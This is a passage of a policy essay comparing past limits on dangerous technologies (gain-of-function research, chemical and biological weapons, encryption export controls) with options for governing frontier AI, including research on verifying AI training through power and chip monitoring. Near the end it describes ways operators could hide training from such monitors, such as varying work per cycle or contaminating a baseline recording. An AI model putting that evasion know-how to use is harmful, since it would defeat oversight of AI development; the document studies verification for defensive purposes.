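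A US advisory board asked both teams to leave the details out of their papers, but it changed its mind in March 2012, and the journals printed both papers in full. Flu researchers had agreed that January to pause such experiments for 60 days, and the pause lasted about a year. The Dutch government made Fouchier obtain an export licence before he could send his manuscript to an American journal. He applied under protest and received one.

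In October 2014, after accidents at federal laboratories had potentially exposed dozens of workers to live anthrax, the White House paused funding for experiments that could make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous. NIH stopped about 20 projects and later let roughly half of them resume. In December 2017 the government replaced the pause with a special review for research that might create a germ capable of causing a pandemic. Only a handful of projects went through the review, partly because the agency funding a project decided whether to submit it.

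The Biden administration wrote broader rules in 2024, which were due to take effect on May 6, 2025. The day before, President Trump signed Executive Order 14292, which suspended federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function" research. Gain-of-function research gives an organism new abilities, and under the order it is dangerous when it makes a germ more harmful. The order also called for a new policy within 120 days, but the policy took more than a year.

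The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) bans federal funding for work that could have serious consequences for society and has one of seven results. These include making a germ more harmful or more transmissible, helping it evade vaccines or drugs, and recreating an extinct one, such as the 1918 flu virus. The ban also covers mirror organisms, hypothetical microbes built from mirror images of natural molecules. A new independent body must review work that might produce such a result. A scientist who fails to report a banned result can lose federal funding for up to five years. NIH's *Announcement* (2026) called the ban the first explicit prohibition of such research.

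Unlike the Biological Weapons Convention, this policy restricts research mainly according to what it produces, so a scientist who sincerely wants a vaccine can still break the rules. Officials don't need to judge motives, but they must decide what counts as a serious consequence and must also weigh possible medical benefits.

The Chinese news site Huxiu reports that Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who has long wanted tighter rules, thinks the result could be either too strict or too lax. It also reports that 40 projects suspended in 2025 remain on hold, about half of them on tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable. The American Society for Microbiology warned in CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* that the policy would make it harder to respond to outbreaks. But Wain-Hobson, in *Headwinds and harm*, challenges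 critics to name one drug, vaccine or diagnostic test that came from dangerous gain-of-function research. That is a fair challenge to the bird flu experiments but a weak argument for suspending tuberculosis research.

The policy applies to every federal agency that conducts or funds life sciences research, which would include the Pentagon. An agency head can request a faster review for work "critical to national security". This speeds up decisions on borderline research but does not lift the ban on the most dangerous kind. The review body's annual reports will omit information that might compromise national security, so the public may not learn how often military projects use the faster review.

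The policy's largest gap is that laboratories without federal funding are only "strongly encouraged" to follow it, because a full ban would need a new law. The policy also permits purely computational research, such as designing a new virus with software, unless it involves a foreign person, institution or country on a government list. The White House will set up a group to watch how AI affects biology.

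It is too early to tell whether the 2026 ban will last. The policy gives agencies 180 days, until January 2027, to issue their own guidance, although Mondaq's *New Federal Policy Prohibits Certain Gain-of-Function Research And Restricts Certain International Projects* gives the limit as 120 days. The 2025 suspension continues in the meantime. The researchers' pause lasted one year and the funding pause lasted three, and the government replaced the later review systems when administrations or opinions changed.

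### Inspectors in chemical plants

The Chemical Weapons Convention opened for signature in 1993 and took effect in 1997. It defines its ban by purpose, since many poisonous chemicals have ordinary uses, but it also lists specific chemicals and sets thresholds in tonnes. Governments must declare what their chemical plants make, and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), an agency in The Hague, can then inspect plants above a certain size.

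| Category | Example | Civilian use | Plants open to routine inspection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | sarin, a nerve agent | almost none | all declared plants |
| Schedule 2 | thiodiglycol, an ingredient of mustard gas | inks and dyes | usually above 10 tonnes a year |
| Schedule 3 | phosgene, a First World War gas | plastics | above 200 tonnes a year |
| Other organic chemicals | formaldehyde | glues | above 200 tonnes a year |

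Before the Covid pandemic, the OPCW carried out about 240 industrial inspections a year. Inspectors compare a plant's equipment and records with its declaration, and may take samples to check for banned chemicals. Companies can cover equipment or withhold documents that would reveal trade secrets, provided they satisfy the inspectors another way. Members can also demand a short-notice inspection of any site in another member's territory, but none is known to have done so.

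Chemical companies helped to design this system. American and European trade associations advised the negotiators during the 1980s, and companies let governments practise inspections in their plants. The companies wanted rules that protected their secrets. They also wanted to distance themselves from chemical warfare after Iraq used gas against Iran with the help of Western supplies. The treaty restricts trade in some chemicals with countries that have not joined. When the US Senate debated ratification in 1997, the main American trade association lobbied for it because its members would have lost exports if the United States had stayed out.

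Armies had also come to value gas less, because protective suits reduced its effect on trained troops and old munitions leaked. Congress had ordered the destruction of most of the American stockpile in 1985, eight years before the treaty. Eight countries declared about 72,000 tonnes of chemical agents. Russia finished destroying its declared stocks in 2017, and the United States destroyed its last rocket filled with sarin in Kentucky in July 2023. The United States finished 11 years after the final deadline, mainly because burning or neutralising nerve gas safely near towns is slow and expensive.

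### Syria and Russia

Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013, weeks after a sarin attack killed hundreds of people near Damascus and the United States threatened air strikes. It declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, and the OPCW oversaw their removal and destruction. But Syria had hidden part of its programme. By 2015 inspectors had found traces of nerve agents that the government could not explain, and investigators later blamed its forces for further attacks with sarin and chlorine. One of these attacks killed 43 people in Douma in 2018.

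Chlorine is hard to control because towns need it to clean their water. Governments cannot ban it, so a violation depends entirely on how someone uses it. The penalties were also weak. Russia vetoed an extension of the UN investigation in 2017, but OPCW members then gave their own staff the power to name those responsible, and in 2021 they suspended Syria's voting rights. After President Bashar al-Assad fell in December 2024, the new government let inspectors in. The OPCW estimated that more than 100 sites might have had links to the chemical weapons programme, several times as many as Assad had declared.

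Russia also kept some chemical weapons. In 2018, months after it announced that it had destroyed its stockpile, attackers in England used Novichok, a Soviet-designed nerve agent, against a former Russian spy. A British woman later died after handling a discarded bottle of it. Homeland Security Newswire's *Our Picks* notes that the same type of agent poisoned the Russian dissident Alexei Navalny, who fell ill in 2020. Russia denies responsibility for both poisonings. A few grams are enough for an assassination, and an inspection system designed to find plants that make tonnes of chemicals is unlikely to detect so little.

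These violations are serious, but inspectors verified the destruction of Syria's declared stocks and found evidence that its declaration was false. Nobody had comparable evidence about Biopreparat until its scientists disclosed the program.

### Why biology has no inspectors

The treaty on chemical weapons took two decades longer than the one on biological weapons but was stronger, partly because governments and their generals valued chemical weapons more. In 1969, according to the U.S. Department of State, American negotiators argued that many countries kept chemical weapons to deter attack and would not give them up without "reliable assurance" that others were doing the same. Biological weapons seemed less useful, so governments accepted a treaty with no way to check compliance.

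Timing also mattered. The Soviet Union resisted foreign inspectors in 1972 but accepted them under Mikhail Gorbachev in the late 1980s, while negotiators were still working on the chemical treaty.

Biological weapons are also harder to inspect for than chemical ones. An army needs many tonnes of gas to fight a war, and making that much takes big plants and large purchases of ingredients. A laboratory can grow bacteria from a tiny sample and destroy the evidence before an inspector arrives. A threshold in tonnes would be useless, because less than a gram of anthrax can kill dozens of people.

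Members of the Biological Weapons Convention spent years negotiating checks on compliance. Their draft would have required declarations and visits to laboratories, but the Bush administration rejected it in July 2001. The administration argued that the visits would not catch a country determined to cheat and could expose American biodefence and drug-company secrets. The American drug industry shared the concern about secrets, because a valuable strain of bacteria can be a trade secret.

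Weeks later the *New York Times* reported that the CIA had built copies of a Soviet germ bomb and that the Pentagon had assembled a small germ factory from ordinary commercial equipment. Officials said both were defensive studies of what an enemy might do. They may well have been, but an inspector would have had difficulty confirming it, and agencies with such projects had their own reasons to prefer a treaty without visits.

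Inspectors can find a biological programme if they have enough power. After the 1991 Gulf War, UN inspectors discovered that Iraq had imported about 39 tonnes of growth media, the nutrients used to culture bacteria, far more than its hospitals needed. Iraq admitted in 1995 that it had made biological weapons. But it had accepted the inspectors after losing a war, and few governments would give foreigners the same access voluntarily.

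In September 2025 President Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States would lead an effort to enforce the Biological Weapons Convention with an AI verification system. He did not explain how it would work. Software might well spot unusual purchases like Iraq's, but it would need a laboratory's internal records to judge what the laboratory was doing, and the United States refused to open such records to inspectors in 2001.

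## Did governments' limits on encryption hold, and whom did they make safer?

Encryption is software, so its history is a closer precedent for AI models than the history of germs or nerve agents. From the 1970s the US government tried to keep strong encryption from foreigners and criminals, and in 2000 it largely gave up. During that period the NSA helped make the main civilian standard stronger against most attackers but weak enough that a very rich one might break it. The government's limits probably helped American eavesdroppers for a while, but they also left websites, including American ones, vulnerable long after the government had dropped the limits.

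Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. A key is a string of ones and zeros, called bits, that directs the scrambling. An attacker without the key can try every possible one, which is called a brute-force attack, and each extra bit doubles the number of keys to try. A 40-bit key has about 1.1 trillion possibilities. A 56-bit key has 16 more bits, so it has 65,536 times as many possibilities, or about 72 quadrillion. A longer key helps only if the method has no other weakness, because a flaw in the scrambling can let an attacker find the key without trying every possibility.

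### The Data Encryption Standard

In the early 1970s a bank asked IBM to protect the messages between its cash machines and its central computer. Without protection, a thief who tapped the line could record the message that authorised a withdrawal and resend it until the machine was empty. The National Bureau of Standards, a civilian agency, meanwhile wanted a single method to protect the government's unclassified data, and it asked the NSA for help. In 1977 the bureau adopted IBM's design as the Data Encryption Standard, or DES.

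The NSA was divided over whether to help. According to an internal NSA history, once top secret and now partly declassified, the agency's eavesdroppers feared that a good standard would spread to foreign governments, drug traffickers and terrorists. But the agency had recently discovered that the Soviet Union was intercepting American government and defence industry telephone calls on a large scale. It decided that protecting American communications mattered more, and then considered how to limit the damage to its own work.

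The NSA wanted the Data Encryption Standard to resist every attack except an enormous brute-force search. It worked with IBM to strengthen the algorithm, but tried to persuade the company to cut the key from 64 bits to 48. They compromised on 56 bits, which made a brute-force attack 256 times easier than it would have been with 64.

The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's public report, *Involvement of NSA in the Development of the Data Encryption Standard* (1978), stated that the NSA had "convinced IBM that a reduced key size was sufficient" and had not tampered with the design. This is compatible with the internal history but omits that the NSA wanted a key short enough for someone with very expensive equipment to find.

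Critics were more suspicious of the substitution tables, which replace each group of six bits with four others. IBM would not fully explain how it had chosen them, and many people suspected that the NSA had hidden a way to break the encryption. *The Data Encryption Standard (DES) and its strength against attacks* (Coppersmith, 1994), written by a member of IBM's team, gave the explanation two decades later. By 1974 the team knew of an attack called differential cryptanalysis, which outside researchers did not publish until about 1990. The attacker gets a machine to encrypt pairs of messages that differ in a known way, then looks for patterns in how the results differ. If some patterns are common enough, they reveal the key.

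IBM chose the tables to make such patterns rare. For any given difference going into a table, at most a quarter of the possible pairs could produce the same difference coming out. A useful pattern has to pass through many tables, and its chance of surviving falls rapidly with each one. Eli Biham and Adi Shamir, who developed the attack independently, estimated that they would need the target's machine to encrypt about 160 trillion messages of their choosing, which nobody could arrange in practice.

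Coppersmith says IBM kept its reasons secret after discussions with the NSA, because publishing them would have revealed an attack that worked against many other countries' ciphers. He was defending tables he had helped design, but other cryptographers could check his argument against the published standard. It is less clear who deserves credit for the tables' strength. The NSA's history says the agency worked to strengthen them, while the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence says it only "indirectly assisted". Either way, DES protected the banks that used it better than its critics realised, but the secrecy kept those banks from knowing this.

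The NSA was less helpful to researchers outside government. In 1976 Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman at Stanford described public-key cryptography, which lets strangers communicate securely without first exchanging a secret key. The NSA says it "hunted diligently" for a way to stop such work from becoming public. Its lawyers drafted a bill to create a board that could restrict sensitive papers for up to five years, with prison for violators, but the bill never became law. The agency had reviewed a grant application for the work that led to RSA, the best-known public-key method, and returned it without comment because nobody there recognized the threat.

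### Export licences and the Clipper chip

Americans could legally use encryption of any strength at home, but US law treated it as a munition and restricted its export. The National Academies' *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996) reported that most products with keys longer than 40 bits still fell under the arms export rules, unless the State Department transferred control of them to the Commerce Department. The usual export limit was 512 bits for RSA, which attackers break by factoring a large number instead of trying every key.

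These rules also weakened products that Americans used. A software company that wanted foreign customers had to maintain two versions or sell everyone the weak one. In *Key Escrow from a Safe Distance*, Blaze (2011) recalls that the threat of losing the world market was enough to discourage companies from building strong encryption into their products and standards.

In 1992 AT&T announced a device that would encrypt telephone calls with DES. Officials worried that criminals would use it to defeat wiretaps, so the NSA hurriedly designed an alternative, the Clipper chip. Clipper used a secret NSA cipher with an 80-bit key, and companies would be free to export it. But at the start of each call, the chip transmitted an encrypted copy of that call's key. Two government agencies would each hold part of the information needed to decrypt it and give their parts to investigators with legal authority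 for a wiretap.

The government persuaded AT&T to replace DES with the Clipper chip and promised to buy a significant number of the new devices, which cost more than $1,000 each. AT&T recalled the DES models. This is a fairly clear case of a government that also controlled export licences using its purchases to change a safety feature in a civilian product. But the purchases didn't create a market, and no other company ever made a full product with the chip.

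In 1994 Matt Blaze, then a researcher at AT&T, found a flaw in Clipper. The chip checked that the locked copy of the key was genuine, but the check was too short to be reliable. A determined user could get the chip to accept a worthless copy and then use the NSA's strong cipher without the government being able to listen. The government replied in NIST's *Statement in Response to Blaze Key Escrow Paper* that the flaw did not endanger users' privacy, which was true, and that the trick was too slow for telephone calls. It added that anyone who wanted to avoid wiretaps would probably use a different device. This was a reasonable reply to Blaze, but it undercut the case for Clipper, which was meant to keep wiretaps working against criminals.

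Clipper had larger problems than this flaw. A database of everyone's keys would have been an attractive target for spies, and foreign customers had little reason to buy a product that the US government could unlock. Blaze also points out that Clipper required a special chip just as ordinary software was becoming able to encrypt at almost no cost. Officials tried several revised schemes called "key recovery". From the end of 1996, they let companies export 56-bit encryption products if the companies promised to develop such a scheme.

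### Why the export limits gave way

By then DES's 56-bit keys no longer gave enough protection. In July 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group, announced that it had spent less than $250,000 building a machine to search for DES keys. The machine tested more than 88 billion keys a second and solved a public challenge in 56 hours, after trying about a quarter of the possible keys. At a government workshop in 1976, most participants had expected such a machine to cost at least $10 million and to need between six months and ten years to try every key.

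The table shows how long a search of every key would take at that speed. The machine was built only for DES, so the other rows are illustrations.

| Key length | Example | Possible keys | Time to try them all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 bits | export products | 1.1 trillion | 12 seconds |
| 48 bits | the NSA's proposal for DES | 281 trillion | 53 minutes |
| 56 bits | DES | 72 quadrillion | 9.5 days |
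| 64 bits | IBM's original length | 18 quintillion | 6.6 years |
| 80 bits | Clipper | 1.2 septillion | 435,000 years |

The EFF built the machine to embarrass the government, which had claimed that cracking one DES message would take months and millions of dollars' worth of computers. The result didn't show that DES had been a bad choice in 1977, since most of the scientists the Senate committee consulted had correctly expected it to last at least five to ten years. But after twenty years, the government was still pressing companies to use nothing stronger.

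Commercial demand probably did the most to end the limits. Online shops and banks needed encryption that customers would trust, and American software companies complained that they were losing foreign sales. The rules did not bind their foreign competitors. A survey cited by the EFF had found DES in 281 foreign products and 466 American ones, so a buyer in Germany or Japan who could not get it from an American company could get it elsewhere. By 1999 more than half of the House of Representatives had co-sponsored a bill to relax the rules.

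Published code made the rules look absurd as well as ineffective. In 1994 the State Department allowed the export of a cryptography textbook with source code printed in it, but refused a licence for a disk containing the same code, even though anyone abroad could buy the book and type the code in. The EFF published its design for the DES machine only on paper, because putting it on the internet might have been a crime.

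The mathematician Daniel Bernstein also challenged the export rules in court, and in 1996 a federal judge in California ruled that source code is speech protected by the First Amendment. An appeals panel agreed in 1999. The full appeals court decided to rehear the case, but the Commerce Department relaxed its rules in January 2000 before the court could rule, perhaps partly to avoid a final defeat. The new rules let companies export most mass-market products with strong encryption after a review, but kept some controls, including those on sales to countries under embargo.

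### The weak settings that stayed behind

The limits continued to affect security after their repeal because programmers had built the weak export versions of encryption into the software that protects web traffic. Servers that could use strong encryption often kept the weak option too, so that old foreign browsers could still connect. After 2000 hardly anyone needed that option, but many administrators never switched it off.

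In March 2015 researchers announced a flaw called FREAK, which could let an attacker who controlled part of the network downgrade a secure connection to export-grade encryption. According to Censys' *The FREAK Attack* (2015), 36.7 percent of secure web servers with browser-trusted certificates still accepted this weak encryption, as did 9.6 percent of the million most popular domains. LWN noted that one affected site belonged to the NSA.

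Two months later, *Imperfect Forward Secrecy* (Adrian, Bhargavan and colleagues, 2015) described Logjam, a related flaw in another method of agreeing on keys. It initially affected 8.4 percent of the top million domains and 14.8 percent of one common type of mail server. A third flaw linked to export-era encryption, DROWN, followed in 2016. *A Retrospective on the Use of Export Cryptography*, a conference talk from that year, found that 2 percent of trusted servers were still vulnerable to FREAK and 1 percent to Logjam, but 16 percent to DROWN.

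These figures count vulnerable servers, not people whose data was stolen. Besides the export rules, FREAK depended on bugs in browsers, and Logjam on a flaw in the design of the web's security protocol. Administrators had also had fifteen years to remove the old settings. Still, the weak option existed only because of the export rules, and the most obvious victims would have been ordinary web users in every country. Matthew Green, a cryptographer who coordinated the disclosure of FREAK, concluded that backdoors "will always turn around and bite you", according to AFP's *Newly found online security flaw stems from 1990s* (2015). "Always" is too strong for a few cases, but in 2015 a university laboratory could break encryption that the NSA could break in the 1990s.

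### What police and intelligence agencies lost

The government had a serious case for its limits. Encryption protects a kidnapper's calls as well as a bank's, and a wiretap order is of little use if police can't understand what they record. Intelligence agencies have even more to lose, because foreign governments' messages can warn of an attack, and no court order will make those governments hand over their keys. Some NSA officials in the 1970s opposed even discussing cryptography in public, for fear that poorer countries would notice the weaknesses in their own encryption and buy better equipment. The export rules may well have kept those countries' messages readable for years. Outsiders can't measure that benefit, because an agency that reads another government's messages has every reason to hide it.

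Public wiretap figures for 2010 show, according to Blaze, that investigators encountered encryption in only six of 3,194 cases and that it never stopped them from getting the evidence. At the time, phones and messaging apps did not yet encrypt most conversations by default. By the end of the decade, American police were reporting hundreds of encrypted wiretaps a year and could not read most of them. Wiretap reports also leave out cases in which police did not seek an order because they expected encryption.

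Blaze argues that investigators adapted by getting messages from the phones and computers at either end, where they are not encrypted. This works against a chosen suspect but takes too much work to use on everyone, which he considers an advantage. Intelligence agencies seem to have adapted too. Adrian and colleagues estimated that a state could break one widely shared setting and then read connections to 66 percent of the servers behind one common type of private network. They thought leaked documents were consistent with the NSA having done so, though this is an inference. Ending the export limits made eavesdropping harder, but agencies could still do it.

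### How encryption differs from frontier AI

The encryption the government tried to control ran on an ordinary personal computer, and a capable student could write it from a published paper. Training a frontier model takes a data centre full of scarce chips, so officials have far fewer organisations to regulate. In June 2026 a single export directive to Anthropic took two models off the market. No directive to one company could have taken DES off the market, because it was in hundreds of products from many countries.

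Encryption software was also very easy to copy, and a copy worked as well as the original. The same is true of a model's weights once somebody publishes or steals them, though running a large model requires much more hardware. But a company selling encryption software had to give customers the program, whereas an AI company can sell access to a model for years while keeping the weights on its own servers.

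Encryption is itself a safety measure, so weakening it directly exposed the people who relied on it. But most users lose nothing when a filter stops a chatbot from helping with a nerve agent. A filter that blocks help with hacking is closer to the encryption case, because the people who defend networks need to find the same flaws as the people who attack them.

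## Why did some limits hold and others fail, and which does frontier AI resemble?

No single theory of arms control explains all of the nuclear, biological, chemical and encryption cases. Frontier AI does not closely match any of them, because the best comparison depends on the safety measure. Limits on how an army uses a model have most in common with the ban on biological weapons, which depends on purpose and has no inspectors. Limits on very large training runs are closer to nuclear safeguards, because these runs need chips and electricity that inspectors could measure.

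### Five explanations

One explanation is that whether a limit holds depends on how easily an outsider can tell a technology's military uses from its civilian ones, and on how widely armies and businesses use it. If the two uses look alike, inspectors have to look more closely. If the technology is widely used, close inspection also reveals a lot about other weapons and products. According to this theory, states can usually cope with one of these problems but rarely with both. A battleship is easy to tell from a cargo ship, so the naval treaties of the 1920s and 1930s did not need inspectors in shipyards. Hacking tools are widely used, and their military and civilian uses are hard to tell apart.

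*Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) focuses on the military secrets that inspection exposes. In its model, one state might arm in secret and a rival might monitor it. A deal can hold only if the rival's chance of detecting secret arming in a given period is between a minimum and a maximum. The state gains by cheating if the chance is below the minimum, which is higher if the state could arm quickly or gain a lot by doing so. Above the maximum, monitoring reveals enough about other military secrets that the rival would do better to exploit what it has learned, by attacking or by building up its own forces, than to keep the deal.

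The states can make a deal without inspectors if spies and satellites can reach the minimum on their own. Otherwise they need inspectors, and a deal is possible only when the minimum is no higher than the maximum. If inspections revealed only whether a state was cheating, a deal would always be possible, however tempting it was to cheat, because the inspectors could go everywhere.

Iraq had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996 but continued to obstruct inspectors. Coe and Vaynman argue that it did so to protect Saddam Hussein, because the office that had hidden the programmes also handled his personal security and the CIA had infiltrated the inspection teams. In the 1980s, the United States proposed inspecting Soviet missile sites anywhere at any time, then realised that it could not accept such inspections itself. The two sides agreed to narrower inspections in the Intermediate-Range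 Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987. The Americans also devised a sensor that could detect banned missiles leaving a missile factory without revealing the technical details of the others.

These cases fit the theory well, but Coe and Vaynman judge the danger of inspection largely from what officials said, and officials can use secrecy as an excuse. Soviet leaders eventually concluded that their military's objections were more about hiding waste and incompetence. Coe and Vaynman also credit better satellites for the 1972 agreement on long-range missiles, after similar talks had failed in 1964. The technology theory explains that agreement about as well, because by 1972 the superpowers had moved many missiles into underground silos, which made them easier to tell from space rockets.

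A simpler explanation is that governments give up weapons they don't expect to need, or accept a limit that hurts a rival more than it hurts them. *The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018) distinguishes the aims of disarmament, stability and advantage, and finds that policymakers have often pursued several at once, as President Nixon did in the 1972 treaty on missile defences. Explaining limits by military value can easily become circular, because the most obvious sign that a government did not value a weapon is that it gave the weapon up.

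The number of governments or companies with the technology should matter too, since a few can agree on limits and monitor each other more easily than a hundred can. According to *What History Can Teach* (Cameron, 2020), the superpowers used arms control partly to contain challenges to their joint dominance. The few states that have a technology may find it easier to restrict everyone else than to restrict themselves.

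Finally, companies can help a rule succeed if they gain from it. They know how their plants work, and they can lobby for or against the rule.

### Comparing the cases

The ratings in this table are rough judgements. The last four rows cover frontier AI.

| Limit | Can outsiders tell forbidden work from permitted work? | What checks could expose | Military value at stake | Who has the capability | Industry's interest | Result |
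|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baruch Plan, 1946 | rarely | Soviet military secrets | very high | one state, with another catching up | small | no agreement |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty | yes, at declared sites | little beyond nuclear sites | high | few states | access to civilian technology | mostly held |
| Biological Weapons Convention | rarely | drug and biodefence secrets | low for the US, high for the Soviet Union | many laboratories | opposed inspections | US largely complied, Soviet Union cheated |
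| Chemical Weapons Convention | often, at large plants | trade secrets, partly protected | declining | many states | kept its trade and reputation | mostly held, with serious violations |
| Encryption export limits | no | no inspections | high for eavesdroppers | companies in many countries | lost sales | mostly dropped in 2000 |
| AI use limits | rarely | classified prompts | possibly high | several developers | lost contracts | mostly weak |
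| AI capability testing | not necessary | flaws in models | low, unless a test blocks a release | several developers | delay, but useful warnings | mostly voluntary |
| AI weight security | not necessary | a developer's defences | none given up | several developers | expensive, but protects its property | mostly advice |
| Limits on AI training | perhaps, for large runs | models, code and customers' data | possibly very high | few developers at the frontier | lost growth | no international limit |

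The technology theory cannot explain why nuclear talks failed in 1946 but succeeded in the 1960s, because bomb fuel was still just as hard to tell from reactor fuel. The terms had changed, as the superpowers now asked other countries to give up the bomb but kept their own.

Coe and Vaynman's theory has trouble explaining the Biological Weapons Convention. A secret germ weapons programme was tempting to the Soviet Union and very hard to detect, so the theory predicts that there would be no treaty. Their model excludes states that would not arm even without a deal. That exclusion covers the United States after 1969 but not the Soviet Union, which signed the treaty and violated it.

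Low military value explains why the United States gave up germ weapons, but Soviet officials considered the same weapons and expanded their programme. Military value also does little to explain why so many countries renounced nuclear weapons, though American protection made this easier for some of them. Having few capable actors did not produce agreement in the 1946 nuclear talks, where only two states really mattered, whereas the chemical weapons treaty has more than 190 members. Industry's interests fit the chemical and encryption cases best, but they explain little about nuclear arsenals, which only governments bought.

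With five historical cases and five explanations, almost any combination can be made to fit. Coe and Vaynman point out that the arms races they studied account for almost 40 percent of all arming in the past two centuries, so their cases are important, but there are still only a few. The famous cases are also unrepresentative. When officials expected a limit to fail and never proposed it, they left no treaty or vote for historians to study, so the record probably makes limits look easier than they are. The record may also omit some successes, such as weapons that nobody built because nobody pressed for them.

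Most of these theories also concern treaties between states. The encryption controls were one government's rules for its own exporters, and most AI safety measures are domestic rules, contracts or company policies. A government that regulates its own companies can inspect them without revealing secrets to an enemy, which removes the main obstacle Coe and Vaynman identify.

### Where frontier AI fits

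Use limits are the weakest kind because checking one requires seeing the prompts, which the customer wants to hide on a classified network. A use limit is therefore likely to last only if the customer doesn't much want the forbidden use, or if an official with clearance can check compliance. Governments might do better to limit conduct, such as attacks on hospitals' computers, because victims can observe the effects, although this reveals violations only after the damage is done.

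Capability tests don't require anyone to sort one use from another, because they measure what a model can do for any user. The Pentagon also gives up little by allowing them and may learn something useful. These advantages apply mainly within one country. An American developer has much less reason to let Chinese officials test its best model, since the officials would learn its weaknesses.

Securing model weights against theft barely counts as arms control, since a state that guards its own models gives up nothing. It has better prospects than the other measures because developers, intelligence agencies and militaries all want it. However, a rival has no reason to insist on it and may hope to steal the weights.

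Limits on training are harder to match to a past case. Like uranium enrichment, frontier training uses equipment that inspectors can find. But AI chips have far more civilian uses than centrifuges, and a data centre may hold confidential data from hundreds of customers. A strict limit would also require armed forces to give up a capability they may consider decisive, and the nuclear talks of 1946 failed over that issue. Even if inspection becomes feasible, governments might not yet want it.

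### How inspectors might check an AI agreement

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides verification into two jobs. Inspectors have to confirm that declared work happened as claimed and followed the rules, and that nobody is doing undeclared work in a known or hidden data centre.

Baker and colleagues describe six ways of doing this, any of which might be enough if fully developed:

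- security features built into AI chips
- devices that read the traffic between chips
- sensors that measure power use and other physical signals
- programmes for whistleblowers
- interviews with staff
- national intelligence work

Whistleblowers and interviews need little new technology, but they depend on how many people know about a violation and how loyal those people are. Baker and colleagues expect that operators will be able to bypass the chip features and outside devices until researchers make substantial progress.

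Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, judged that states could not yet verify rules on data centre computing but could after five years of serious effort. For AI-enabled weapons, they expected the prospects for verification to improve only from "very limited" to "limited". These are expert judgements about equipment that mostly did not exist yet, and they assume governments will pay for it.

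Researchers have since tested some of the pieces. In large-scale training, many chips calculate together and then exchange results about once a second, which makes a data centre's power use rise and fall in a rhythm. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) describes a detector that follows this rhythm as it drifts. The detector found at least 96 percent of training runs that the operator did not try to hide, with a false alarm rate of 1 percent. It needed only two power readings a second.

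Of eight ways to hide training, only extreme variation in the amount of work per cycle defeated the detector. This hid the training in up to 73 percent of five-minute observations, but the detector still caught at least 87 percent of such runs over a day. In small training experiments, it also required about 1.9 to 3.7 times as much computing to reach the same result. However, all the power data came from simulations, and other equipment with a similar rhythm could set off the detector.

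In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) used real hardware, though only one chip and a small model. He clamped a sensor around the chip's power cable and recorded the current while the chip did permitted work, such as answering prompts. A program flagged any current that looked different. It caught all 188 episodes of training hidden among permitted work on the test day, with a median delay of three seconds, and gave one false alarm in almost nine hours of permitted work.

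Kimpson's method depends on an honest initial recording. A 28-minute recording set the alarm threshold, and adding about a minute and a half of training to it completely concealed one kind of hidden training. The alarm still went off for ordinary training, so an inspector who tested it that way would have thought it was working.

Inspectors could also rerun some of the work an operator claims to have done. Small rounding differences used to make this unreliable, because a cheat could blame any mismatch on the hardware. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) reports predicting language models' outputs exactly on four types of Nvidia chip, provided the verifier knows certain details of the original set-up. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes recording digital fingerprints of all data entering or leaving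 a data centre. The operator would later have to match these fingerprints to its declared work, which would help show that the declaration is complete, but not that the declared work is safe.

Monitoring built into the chips themselves is less advanced. Some AI chips can already run code in a protected area and prove what ran there without revealing the model. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), this does not yet work for jobs that span several chips, and frontier training uses hundreds or thousands.

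A cruder approach needs less new technology. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, would have inspectors continuously monitor chip use in declared data centres. It would also allow restrictions on the connections between chips, so that the chips could run models for users but not train a large one. The draft cites American slaughterhouses, which cannot operate without federal inspectors on site, as a precedent for constant government monitoring of private businesses.

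The power meters are promising for the same reason as the missile factory sensor of the 1980s. They could show that someone is training a model while revealing little about the model itself, so an agreement that used them could satisfy both of Coe and Vaynman's conditions. But each side would have to trust the meters, and nobody has yet tested a complete system in a working data centre against a government determined to cheat. Baker and colleagues also note that a developer could follow a technical rule, such as a cap on computing, without removing the danger the rule was meant to address.

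### Does the nuclear comparison help?

Matthijs Maas, who studies AI law and policy, argued in 2019 that nuclear history offers some hope for controlling military AI. Norms and institutions slowed the spread of nuclear weapons, and small groups of experts helped persuade governments to accept controls. But he also warned that complex military systems have accidents their operators do not foresee, so a promise to keep a human in control may not make them safe.

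OpenAI's leaders suggested in 2023 that the world might eventually need something like the International Atomic Energy Agency for superintelligence. *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) notes that critics often dismiss this idea because of differences in the technology, in enforcement and in the role of states. The paper looks for AI equivalents of 24 of the agency's verification tools, without taking a side.

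Krawec rates a database of public information as highly feasible, since researchers could build one without anyone's permission. She rates voluntary reports by developers as moderately feasible, and a compulsory inventory of data centre hardware as the least feasible because it needs an authority that can demand one. The nuclear agency relies heavily on compulsory inventories, so copying only the easiest parts of its system would leave out most of what makes it effective.

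Critics of the nuclear comparison are right about models, because someone can steal a copy without an inspector finding anything missing. The comparison works better for chips, which are physical objects made by a small number of manufacturers. But even if chips can be controlled, the Non-Proliferation Treaty is a precedent for leading states keeping a technology from others while continuing to develop it themselves. The United States and China might find a similar bargain attractive, but it would not slow their own development.

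*Why Arms Control Must Fail* (Trachtenberg, 2025) makes the broader objection that meaningful arms control is impossible because the United States wants to preserve the existing order while its rivals want to overturn it. The 1987 missile treaty is evidence against a claim this strong, because the two superpowers agreed to destroy a whole class of weapons. But the United States withdrew from that treaty in 2019 after accusing Russia of breaking it, so Trachtenberg's argument may be stronger as a claim about how long agreements last.

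### If training becomes cheaper or more scattered

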